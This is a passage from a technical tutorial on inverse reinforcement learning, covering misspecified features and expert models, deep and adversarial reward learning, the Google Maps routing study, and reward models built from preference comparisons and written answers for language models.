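With a linear reward, the set can be as simple as a line. In the ferry example, it contains the weights (c, −1.10, c) for toll, hill and free road, where c is any number. For some new routes, all of these weights give the same probability relative to the plain route. A toll road over two hills has the features (1, 2, 0), so its return is c − 2.20, compared with c for the plain route, and every member of the set makes it a ninth as likely. In general, the data determine the comparison between two routes if the difference in their feature counts is a weighted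 sum of differences between routes that were already available. The difference between the ferry and the plain route is (0, 0, −1), which isn't such a sum, so the data don't determine how likely the ferry is relative to the plain route.

A Bayesian posterior also shows this uncertainty, but the prior determines how large it is. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the posterior standard deviation of c is 0.71 after unlimited trips on the four original routes. Trips made after the ferry opens provide new evidence about c. If the driver takes the ferry on 5 percent of them, c is about 1.96.

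## What goes wrong when the features or the model of the expert are wrong?

Demonstrations can fail to determine how much the ferry appeals to the driver even when the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features and the driver chooses routes as the maximum entropy model assumes. Neither assumption is ever exactly true of a person. Errors in these assumptions are harder to notice than ambiguity, because the fit can be unique and stable but still wrong.

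### A reward slightly outside the features

Suppose that the true reward is

r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + ξ(s, a),

where the residual ξ is the part that the features miss, and its absolute value is never more than e. A policy's value is then w·μ(π) plus the expected discounted sum of its residuals. If the learner matches μ_E exactly, the first part is the same for learner and expert. The second part is at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1−γ) in size for each of them, so

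|V(π) − V(π_E)| ≤ 2e/(1−γ).

With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the learner can lose up to 10 out of a maximum possible return of 100. Abbeel and Ng mention this case briefly and call it "graceful degradation" because the loss grows only in proportion to the largest residual.

The loss can be this large. Suppose a motorway has two lanes with the same features, and the true reward is 0.05 above the linear prediction in the left lane and 0.05 below it in the right lane. An expert who always drives on the left and a learner who always drives on the right have the same feature expectations, but the learner gets 0.1 less reward than the expert at every step, or 10 less in total.

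Losing a tenth of the largest return can be serious, because competent policies rarely span the whole range of returns. If every reasonable driver scores between 85 and 95, a loss of 10 is the whole gap between the best and the worst. The bound also depends on the largest residual anywhere on the map. If the features omit a hazard with a reward of −1, and the predicted reward there is 0, then e is 1 and the bound is 200, which is too large to exclude any possible loss. Even if the expert never goes near the hazard, a learner can visit it any number of times without changing its feature expectations.

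Adding features until e is small works if the designer knows what to add, but Junca and Leiva point out that choosing the basis functions in advance can be nontrivial. Gaussian process methods do part of this work by finding nonlinear combinations of features, but they can only combine properties that someone has measured.

### How a missing feature hides

Suppose both hill routes in the four-route example use a narrow road and the other two don't. The driver doesn't mind hills but dislikes narrow roads, with a true weight of −ln 3, or about −1.10. The feature list contains only toll and hill, so maximum entropy gives the −1.10 to hill instead. Its predictions for the four routes are still exactly right, so more trips on the same map won't reveal the error.

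Then the city widens the hill road and opens a narrow flat one. The driver now takes the hill road as often as the plain route, and the narrow flat road a third as often. The model predicts the reverse. The performance guarantee doesn't reveal this error because it covers only the old map. On that map, the hill feature is a perfect proxy for narrowness, so e is zero and a learner that matches μ_E does as well as the driver.

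When a missing feature is imperfectly correlated with a listed one, the listed feature absorbs part of the missing weight. Suppose there are eight routes with no tolls, four over hills and four on flat ground. Three of the hill routes and one of the flat routes are narrow. A wide route contributes 1 to the partition function and a narrow one contributes 1/3, so the hill routes add up to 2 and the flat ones to 10/3. The driver therefore goes over a hill on 37.5 percent of trips. If width isn't a listed feature, the fitted hill weight is ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51, although the driver doesn't mind hills.

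For small weights, a general rule gives nearly the same answer:

fitted weights ≈ true weights + C⁻¹c · (missing weight),

where C is the covariance matrix of the listed features across the available paths and c lists their covariances with the missing feature. Here C is 1/4 and c is 1/8, so the hill absorbs about half of −1.10. Statisticians know this effect from linear regression as omitted variable bias.

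The full record of trips could reveal the error in this case, because the one wide hill route accounts for half of the driver's hill trips, while the model predicts a quarter. A learner that keeps only the average feature counts can't detect this difference. When the correlation is perfect, even the full record doesn't reveal the error.

Regularisation shrinks the hill weight, but the model still attributes the expert's choices to the hill. Adding narrowness to the feature list helps more. The two features have identical values on the old map, so a small penalty on squared weights gives each a weight of −0.55, and the predictions for both new roads are half right. More usefully, a posterior over the weights would now show that the data can't separate the two features.

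### Features that designers forget and demonstrators neglect

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies the same failure in hand-written rewards. In its Lavaland experiment, a designer programs a robot to cross a grid of grass and dirt to reach a target. The training grid has no lava, so the designer writes the reward without thinking about lava, but the test grid contains it.

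Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants instead of as the goal itself. The assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates it, is that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w′ is the written reward and μ′ the feature expectations of the training behaviour it produces, then

P(w′ | w) ∝ exp(β w·μ′),

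where w is the true reward and β measures how carefully the designer chose. Without lava in training, the lava entry of μ′ is zero for every w′, so the written reward gives no information about the lava weight, and its posterior is as wide as its prior. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward therefore stays off the lava.

The robot avoided the lava even in versions of the test where it had no lava feature and had to work from raw observations. This caution only helps if lava looks different from dirt in those observations. It would also keep the robot off a harmless new surface, such as a footbridge.

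A demonstrator can also neglect a feature that is on the list. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. Keeping the cup upright takes so much attention that the arm passes the laptop at all sorts of distances. They model this with a separate degree of attention βᵢ for each feature:

p(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(τ)).

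The demonstrations determine only the products βᵢwᵢ. A product near zero can mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop or that they weren't paying attention to it. Similarly, our driver's toll weight of 0 could mean that the driver doesn't care about tolls or didn't notice the signs.

Their method computes how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulations, because features that people control carefully vary less than they otherwise would. The robot then names the features it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that take them into account. Merker and colleagues note that language models can propose candidate features from a task description, but in their experiments GPT-5.2 only removed irrelevant items from a list of eight.

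In simulation, these targeted requests generally recovered the reward faster than requests about random features. Neglecting one feature, the height above the table, made little difference because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to do well on height. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, their extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra demonstrations made it worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot's own attempt. These figures combine the effect of the explanation with the effect of giving the targeted demonstrations a special weighting. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature itself.

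Asking about listed features doesn't help with a property that neither the designer nor the language model thought of. A feature's variation is also uninformative if the workspace never lets the feature change, because the variation is then zero whether or not the person cares about the feature.

*MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) needs fewer features because it starts from a robot that already behaves fairly well. A person watches and takes over when the robot does something they dislike. The method learns only a residual reward, the difference between the person's reward and the unknown one behind the robot's existing policy, so nobody has to list the properties that policy already handles. However, if the person takes over because of an unlisted property, the method will attribute that objection, too, to correlated features that are listed.

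Chen and colleagues also repeat a common defence of feature matching, that it matches the expert's performance whatever the true weights are. This holds only if the true reward is a linear combination of the features, as the motorway lanes example shows.

### Bias instead of noise

Even with perfect features, the learner's model of how the expert chooses can be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this behavioural misspecification, and notes that the inferred reward is then still well defined but may not be the expert's own. More demonstrations average out random mistakes but not systematic ones.

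Suppose a shortcut fails 1 percent of the time, but a nervous driver behaves as if it failed 5 percent of the time. The driver's true weight on failure is −20, so the shortcut's return feels like −1 and the driver takes it on 27 percent of trips. A learner that uses the real failure rate needs a weight of −100 to explain this, and observing more trips won't correct it. If a second shortcut fails 10 percent of the time and the driver judges that risk correctly, the driver will take it on 12 percent of trips, while the model predicts almost none. As with the narrow road, the wrong weight fits the observed behavior, so the error appears only in a new setting.

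Feature matching is less affected by this problem than reward inference is. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds however the expert chooses actions, so a learner that matches μ_E on the original map does as well as the nervous driver, though it also drives too cautiously. Methods that fit individual actions, such as the action-based model, lack this guarantee because they need not match μ_E.

The expert may also not know all the options. Suppose a driver's satnav shows only the toll route and the route with both a toll and a hill, and the driver takes the first six times and the second twice. A learner that assumes all four routes were available still infers the correct hill weight, −1.10, but its toll weight grows without limit because the driver paid a toll on every trip. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors about the available choices can be catastrophic.

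One remedy is to model people more accurately. Researchers have built versions of inverse reinforcement learning that account for hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, and for sensitivity to risk. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and colleagues confirmed that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites the same line of work for the finding that modelling structured irrationality can give better inferences than assuming perfect rationality.

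Another remedy is to learn the expert's biases from the data as well, but this fails without further assumptions. A driver who avoids hills may dislike them and choose well, or may love them and reliably choose the worst route by their own preferences. Both explanations fit every trip. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simple explanations doesn't reliably identify the right one.

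### Which wrong models can inference tolerate?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines robustness to a wrong model of the expert. A behavioural model is a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes a model F, while the expert follows a different model G. Given the expert's policy, the learner finds a reward r′ such that F(r′) = G(r), where r is the true reward. F is robust to G if every such r′ is equivalent to r, whatever r is. The definition also requires that F never maps inequivalent rewards to the same policy, and that F can produce every policy that G can.

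"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards rank all policies in the same order or, less strictly, that they have the same optimal policies. The table shows which errors each model tolerates.

| The learner assumes | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal expert | none | none |
| The action-based model | wrong degree of randomness | any expert who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest |
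| Maximum causal entropy | wrong degree of randomness | no simple description |

The action-based model is therefore the most forgiving, but it can still fail with a maximum entropy expert. In the earlier example with three paths from A to B, suppose the two paths that share a road each have a return of −0.1 and the third has a return of 0. A maximum entropy expert takes the shared road on 64 percent of trips because it leads to two good paths. An action-based learner wrongly concludes that the best path uses the shared road.

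Assuming the wrong degree of randomness only rescales the reward, so the ranking of routes stays the same. If a learner assumes that our driver is twice as consistent as they are, it infers a hill weight of −0.55 instead of −1.10. But if the randomness differs between features, as in the coffee example, the error also changes their relative weights. A driver who pays full attention to tolls but only half to hills seems to mind hills half as much, relative to tolls, as they really do.

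The scale also matters when the learner has a prior over rewards, because the prior has its own scale. Bajgar and colleagues varied the assumed rationality of the expert in QVIRL with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when the assumed rationality was lower than the expert's true rationality. Overall, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate. This may be because a learner based on near-perfect choices has to treat each mistake as a deliberate preference.

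No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a driver with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger one in ten steps. The later reward must be worth 1/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 2.87, but a learner that assumes γ = 0.99 infers 1.11. The learner still predicts this choice correctly, but if the delay doubles, it predicts that the driver will take the immediate reward 52 percent of the time, when the actual rate is 66 percent. Estimates of human discount rates vary widely, and no single γ fits a hyperbolic discounter at every delay.

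Under the 2022 definition, even a tiny error in the reward counts as a failure, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced equivalence with the distance between rewards used in their transfer results. This distance is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated. Under the new definition, F is robust to G up to ε if r′ is always within ε of r.

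The results for discounting are hardly better. If the two discount factors differ at all, the models are not robust for any ε below 0.5, as long as actions affect what happens next in at least one state. The cause is again potential shaping, which can be arbitrarily large. The same limit applies to errors in the transition probabilities.

A small error in the policy can also make the learner infer the opposite preference. A driver with a hill weight of 0.01 takes the hill on 50.25 percent of trips, and one with a weight of −0.01 takes it on 49.75 percent, so opposite preferences produce almost identical policies. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has such pairs of rewards, and that requiring all rewards to have a fixed size doesn't remove them. Getting the sign wrong does little harm to a driver who barely cares about hills, but it does more to a careless driver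 whose strong preferences hardly show in their choices.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and a short list of features excludes most of those rewards. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the rewards may remove some of the negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed. But the learner can still be biased under such a restriction. Two features, "reward now" and "reward later", are enough to describe the delayed reward in the driver example, and the learner still underestimates the second by a factor of 2.6.

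Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a milder conclusion for linear rewards when experts demonstrate a task in several environments with different transition probabilities. They model the imperfect expert as a maximum entropy expert with slightly wrong reward weights, which are the same in every environment. The learner's loss is then at most of the order of the estimation error, which shrinks with more demonstrations, plus the expert's own loss under the true reward, which remains however many demonstrations there are. If the only error is in the degree of randomness, the expert's loss grows at most with the square of that error.

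This result covers a demonstrator who slightly misunderstands the task, but not the nervous driver. The driver overestimates a 1 percent risk fivefold but judges a 10 percent risk correctly, so no single set of weights explains the driver's choices at both risk levels.

### Goals that no reward on states and actions can express

All these results assume that a true reward exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that there are tasks that no reward on states and actions can express. This holds for each of the three ways to specify a task that the paper considers: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of paths.

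A commuter provides a simple example. Road A and road B both connect home and work, and the commuter wants to return by the road they took in the morning, whichever it was. Write V(AB) for the value of going by A and returning by B. Each value is the sum of a morning reward and an evening reward, so

V(AA) + V(BB) = V(AB) + V(BA).

Both sides contain the same four rewards. It is therefore impossible for AA and BB each to be better than both AB and BA.

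Feature matching does not prevent this failure. Suppose the commuter uses A both ways on half of all days and B both ways on the rest. A learner that goes out on A and back on B half the time, and does the reverse otherwise, uses each road equally often in each direction. It therefore matches the commuter's entire occupancy measure, even though it never takes the same road both ways, which is what the commuter wants. Maximum entropy infers a reward of zero and predicts that the commuter will return by a different road on half of all days.

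Adding the morning's road to the evening state solves the problem, since a reward can then favour returning the same way. However, the designer has to know what the state should record about the past, and every addition multiplies the number of states. Topper, Velasquez and Atia try to learn what to record from the demonstrations, using a method that infers rewards that depend on earlier events.

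Memory doesn't help when the goal is about the probabilities of the actions. For example, a security guard may want their patrol to be unpredictable. The expected value of randomising between two routes lies between the values of the routes, so no reward makes randomising strictly better than always taking the better route. The maximum entropy model could predict the guard's patrols well, but the inferred reward would imply that the guard randomises because they are indifferent between the routes.

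## What remains of these methods when the reward is a neural network?

A designer who leaves narrow roads off the feature list gets the wrong weight for hills. A neural network can learn its own features from raw inputs, such as a map, a robot's joint angles or a text. It can't use a property that the inputs don't record, but the designer no longer has to guess which combinations of inputs matter. The maximum entropy method needs only a small change to train such a network, but the guarantees for linear rewards weaken or disappear.

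### Visit counts instead of feature expectations

Write r_θ(s, a) for the reward from a network with parameters θ. Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's expected discounted sum of ∇r_θ minus the model's. For a linear reward, ∇r_θ is φ, and we are back to the difference in feature expectations. Grouping the terms by state and action gives

Σ (ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)) ∇r_θ(s, a),

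where ρ_E and ρ_θ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the model.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks this way. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the network on every state to get its reward.
2. Use soft value iteration and a forward pass to find the model's visit counts.
3. Subtract these from the expert's visit counts, which leaves one error per state.
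4. Pass the errors back through the network to find the change in each parameter (backpropagation).

In the four-route example, a network can distinguish two drivers that a linear reward cannot. With all rewards at zero, the model gives each route a quarter of the trips, and the error for a route is the driver's share of trips minus the model's. For the first driver, who made 3, 3, 1 and 1 trips, the errors for plain, toll, hill and both are +0.125, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.125. For the second driver, who goes over the hill only on the toll road, they are +0.25, 0, −0.25 and 0. A linear reward uses only the sums of these errors weighted by the toll and hill features, which are (0, −0.25) for both drivers. A network uses the four errors separately, so it can lower the reward of the hill route alone.

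Wulfmeier and colleagues' network needed more demonstrations than GPIRL to perform as well on objectworld, but it did much better than GPIRL on binary world, where similar neighbourhoods can have opposite rewards. They also gave a five-layer network only the raw contents of each cell, without distances or neighbourhood features. This network needed even more data, but its performance approached that of the network with hand-made features.

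### What a zero gradient no longer guarantees

With a linear reward, the maximum entropy likelihood is concave when outcomes are certain, and a zero gradient means that the model matches the expert's feature expectations. Both properties can fail even in a tiny network. Suppose the reward is u·v·hill, where u and v are the weights of two successive layers. The first driver's best hill weight is −1.10, so (u, v) = (1, −1.10) and (−1, 1.10) both maximize the likelihood. Halfway between them is (0, 0), where the reward is zero and the likelihood is lower, so the likelihood can't be concave.

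The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, because changing u has no effect while v is zero, and changing v has no effect while u is zero. If training starts there, the weights never change, even though the model predicts that half the trips go over the hill and only a quarter of the driver's trips do. Random starting weights avoid this point, but a larger network can have many other places where training stalls.

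Part of the matching guarantee still holds, because the derivative of the reward with respect to a last-layer weight is the feature that the weight multiplies. If training converges without a penalty on the weights, the model matches the expert's expectations of the learned last-layer features, so it earns as much as the expert under every weighted sum of them. But nobody knows before training which rewards these sums will include. At (0, 0), for example, the only learned feature, v·hill, is zero everywhere. Gleave and Toyer note that a nonlinear reward loses the original feature-matching justification, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

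The weights also can no longer be interpreted. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the reward unchanged. A network with two hidden layers of 18 units therefore has at least 4 × 10³¹ settings of its weights that give the same reward.

### Sampling paths instead of planning

Wulfmeier and colleagues still had to solve the whole MDP in every round, which requires a map small enough to sweep through and known transition probabilities. A robot arm offers neither. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the partition function from sampled paths instead:

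Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(r_θ(τ_j)) / q(τ_j),

where the M paths τ_j come from a policy that produces each path with probability q(τ_j). Dividing by q corrects for how often the policy takes each path.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the policy q. With the first driver's fitted weights, Z is 8/3. If q is the maximum entropy distribution itself, every sampled path gives exactly 8/3, so one sample is enough. If q takes the plain route only 1 percent of the time, a set of ten samples will miss it 90 percent of the time and underestimate Z. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy under that reward, with a bonus for entropy. The policy gradually becomes a better sampler, and the robot never needs to solve the full problem for each new reward.

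Finn and colleagues taught a real robot to put a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds into a cup, by guiding its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. When they had tried a handwritten reward for the plate task, the robot cracked a plate. The table shows success rates for an earlier method with a fixed sampler, for the policy that guided cost learning produced, and for a new policy trained afterwards on the learned reward.

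| Task and reward | Fixed sampler | Guided cost learning | New policy, same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic in the inputs | 0% | 0% | – |

The quadratic reward is linear in products of the inputs, so its failure supports the case for a network. The 34 percent is less encouraging, because one reason to learn a reward is to plan with it in new situations. In new positions, this reward worked much worse than a policy trained there alongside it. Finn and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations cover too little of the possible variation, and that the reward is therefore accurate only near the paths sampled during training.

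### Training against a discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces artificial samples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, in which the policy is the generator and the expert's behaviour is the real data. GAIL learns a policy without recovering a reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so its output can't be used to infer what the expert wants.

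*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* showed how to get a reward back. This 2016 paper proved that maximum entropy learning from samples is equivalent to training a GAN whose discriminator also receives the generator's probability for each sample. Whole paths turned out to be too noisy for this in practice. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore applied it to single actions. Their discriminator is

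D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where f is a learned function and π the current policy. The policy's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − ln π(a | s). Its expected total is the return under f plus the causal entropy, so the policy solves the maximum causal entropy problem by trial and error.

At convergence D is 0.5, so f(s, a) = ln π_E(a | s), which is the expert's advantage. For the driver who takes the main road on 75 percent of trips and the lane on 25 percent, f is −0.29 for the main road and −1.39 for the lane. Because f includes potential shaping, a planner that uses it can choose poor routes once the map changes.

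Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The shaping term h can absorb the value of being near a rewarding state, leaving g to represent the reward of that state itself. The term g recovers the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the map meets a condition on how its states connect.

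They tested this by disabling and shrinking two legs of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. A new policy trained on g scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's original policy. But restricting the reward to states can lower the score when the robot doesn't change. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, adversarial learning scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward, about the same as the expert, but 892 with a reward on states alone.

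### The Google Maps study

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compares linear and neural rewards on the same routes, which tests how much a network adds when good features already exist. It used 110 million trips for training and another 10 million for validation. The researchers divided the world into regions, each with its own reward parameters, to make a road network of 200 million states manageable. They also merged each road segment that has only one exit with the segment that follows. Merging adds up the segments' features, which is exact for a linear reward but only approximate for a network.

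The receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP) algorithm assumes that drivers consider many alternatives nearby but only the best route farther away. It first finds the best route from every state to the destination with Dijkstra's algorithm. It then runs H steps of soft value iteration, starting from the values of those routes. The model driver follows the resulting random policy for H steps and takes the best route from there.

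RHIP is equivalent to maximum margin planning when H = 0 (if the reward includes the margin), to the action-based model when H = 1, and to maximum entropy when H is unlimited. Of the three equally good paths from A to B, two share a road as far as a second junction. If that junction is one step from A, RHIP assigns half the trips to the shared road when H = 1 and two thirds when H = 2.

A limited horizon also avoids the infinite partition functions that loops can cause. The study proves that the maximum entropy loss is finite when the matrix of exp(reward) between all states except the destination has a largest eigenvalue below 1. In the earlier example of two loops with rewards of −0.5 each, the eigenvalue is 1.21, so this condition fails. With a linear reward, the weights that keep the eigenvalue below 1 form a convex set, so any point between two such weight settings also keeps it below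 1, but this isn't guaranteed for a network's weights.

The researchers compared rewards in nine metropolitan areas. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The table shows the share of driving trips predicted exactly, the average overlap between predicted and actual routes, and the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

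| Reward | Exact match | Overlap | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 42.74% | 68.23% | – |
| Linear in road features | 45.52% | 69.65% | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 46.26% | 69.55% | 3.59 |
| One weight per segment | 49.26% | 70.95% | 26.75 |
| Network plus one weight per segment | 50.30% | 70.86% | 2.88 |

Replacing the linear reward with a network raised the exact match rate by only 0.74 percentage points. Giving every road segment its own weight raised it by 6.52 points over the baseline, which was 86 percent of the total improvement. This reward is still linear, with one yes-or-no feature per segment. Pittsburgh's 1,850 training trips would have been too few to fit these weights, but 110 million trips and an L1 penalty were enough. Adding the network to the segment weights raised the exact match rate by another point and slightly reduced the overlap.

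The network made a much larger difference to the probabilities. The per-segment weights start from the baseline's reward, and the L1 penalty discourages changing all of them at once, so they probably can't correct the reward's overall scale, which determines how random the model's drivers are. The comparison may also understate what networks can do, since this network had only two hidden layers of 18 units.

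The per-segment weights are easy to inspect. In Nottingham, a road with a large positive weight turned out to be listed as private in the database because of a gate, though the gate is never closed. But these weights provide no information about other roads, and reward parameters learned in one region performed worse in others.

The choice of method mattered less, except that maximum margin planning did worse than the others. With the last reward in the table, it predicted 46.8 percent of trips exactly, compared with 49.9 for the action-based model, 50.1 for maximum entropy and 50.3 for RHIP. With the plain linear reward, maximum margin planning did slightly worse than the hand-tuned baseline. RHIP's lead over maximum entropy is small enough to be chance (p = 0.051), but RHIP trained 70 percent faster with H = 10.

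The worldwide driving model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It raised exact matches from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, a relative improvement of 15.9 percent. For mopeds and scooters, which could be tested only in the smaller area, the improvement was 24.1 percent.

### Choosing between two paths

A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths. If we offer the driver only two, with feature counts f₁ and f₂, the maximum entropy distribution becomes

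P(first) = exp(w·f₁) / (exp(w·f₁) + exp(w·f₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(f₁ − f₂))).

This is the logistic function of w·(f₁ − f₂). With our first driver's hill weight of −1.10, the model predicts the driver will prefer the plain route to the hill route three times out of four. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses the same exponential model for demonstrations and comparisons, with different sets of options.

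*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, to train a reward on human judgements. People watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Researchers use the same formula to train reward models for language models, with two answers to a prompt instead of two clips.

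Comparisons have two advantages over demonstrations. The denominator has only two terms, so fitting the reward requires no planning, and the designer can choose which options to compare. Even unlimited trips on the four original routes could not determine c, the value of the plain route relative to the ferry. A designer can ask the driver about that pair before the ferry opens, and if the driver prefers the plain route 88 percent of the time, c is about 2. Gleave and Toyer note that such questions can avoid the ambiguity of demonstrations but take more mental effort to answer.

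### The last layer of a reward model

A typical reward model for language models is a large network whose last layer turns a vector of a few thousand numbers, φ_θ(x, y), into a single score for prompt x and answer y. The score is w·φ_θ(x, y), where w is the last layer's weight vector, so the reward is linear in learned features.

If we freeze the features and train only w, many of the earlier results still apply. The log-likelihood is concave in w. Given the pairs the person saw, the sum of the chosen answers' feature vectors is a sufficient statistic for w. Two language models with the same feature expectations get the same average score under every w.

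The number of features is a problem, though. Suppose there are 4,096 features and 4,000 comparisons, and the differences between the paired feature vectors are linearly independent. Some w then ranks every pair correctly, even if the person answered at random. As with the drivers who never went over the hill, the best weights are infinite, so regularisation is essential. Without it, a unique finite w requires at least 4,096 linearly independent differences and some disagreement in the answers.

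Normally the features change during training, and then these results fail in different ways:

- The likelihood is no longer concave in all the parameters together.
- Totals computed from the old features are useless for fitting the new ones, just as the averages of toll and hill can't supply the average of toll × hill.
- Doubling a feature and halving its weight changes nothing, so a single weight has no meaning by itself.

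The guarantee about average scores also covers only rewards that are linear in the final features. Training shapes those features to predict the comparisons. If no pair differed in whether a cited source exists, the features need not record whether sources exist. Two language models could then have the same feature expectations and the same average score, even though one of them invents its sources.

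### Rewards from written answers

Demonstrations are also available for language models, in the form of answers written by people. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* gives several reasons to learn reward models from these demonstrations instead of from comparisons, which can be noisy, expensive and a risk to privacy.

Writing an answer is an MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Each action has a certain outcome, so chance can't distort the feature counts. Because the state includes all the earlier text, the reward can depend on the past, which it couldn't for the commuter who wants to return by the same road he took in the morning.

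The usual way to learn from written answers is supervised fine-tuning, which makes each token of the human answers more probable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) keeps that objective but requires the language model to be optimal under some reward model. This creates a game much like adversarial imitation, in which the reward model learns to score human answers above the language model's, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The paper cites a result that the reward lost by plain copying can grow with the square of the task's length, so the worst-case loss is a hundred times larger for a text ten times as long.

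*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, without discounting, the objective of ordinary fine-tuning is equivalent to that of IQ-Learn, an inverse reinforcement learning method that learns Q instead of a reward. A fine-tuned model therefore contains a reward for every token. For a maximum entropy expert, the log-probability of each action differs from the reward only by potential shaping, so the log-probability of each token is a valid reward.

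Used alone, this reward adds little. Maximising it with an entropy bonus reproduces the fine-tuned model. Without the bonus, it favours short answers, because log-probabilities are never positive. For example, 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a total reward of −10.5, and 200 give −21. *Beyond Imitation* therefore subtracts a baseline from each token's reward and uses the result for further reinforcement learning. If the baseline were the log-probability under another model that gives these tokens 0.8, each token's reward would be +0.12, and length alone would no longer lower an answer's total.

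MEREQ also uses log-probabilities in place of the unknown reward behind a robot's existing policy. Chen and colleagues fit the residual reward by comparing the features of the person's interventions with those of simulated runs of the current policy. The original policy can be a network of any size, but the residual reward is linear and has only a few weights, so a person can read it.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the whole reward as a program, which an engineer can read and test line by line. An evolutionary search generates candidate programs and improves them using the expert's demonstrations. *GRACE* reports accurate rewards and strong policies on simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions and tasks in Android apps.
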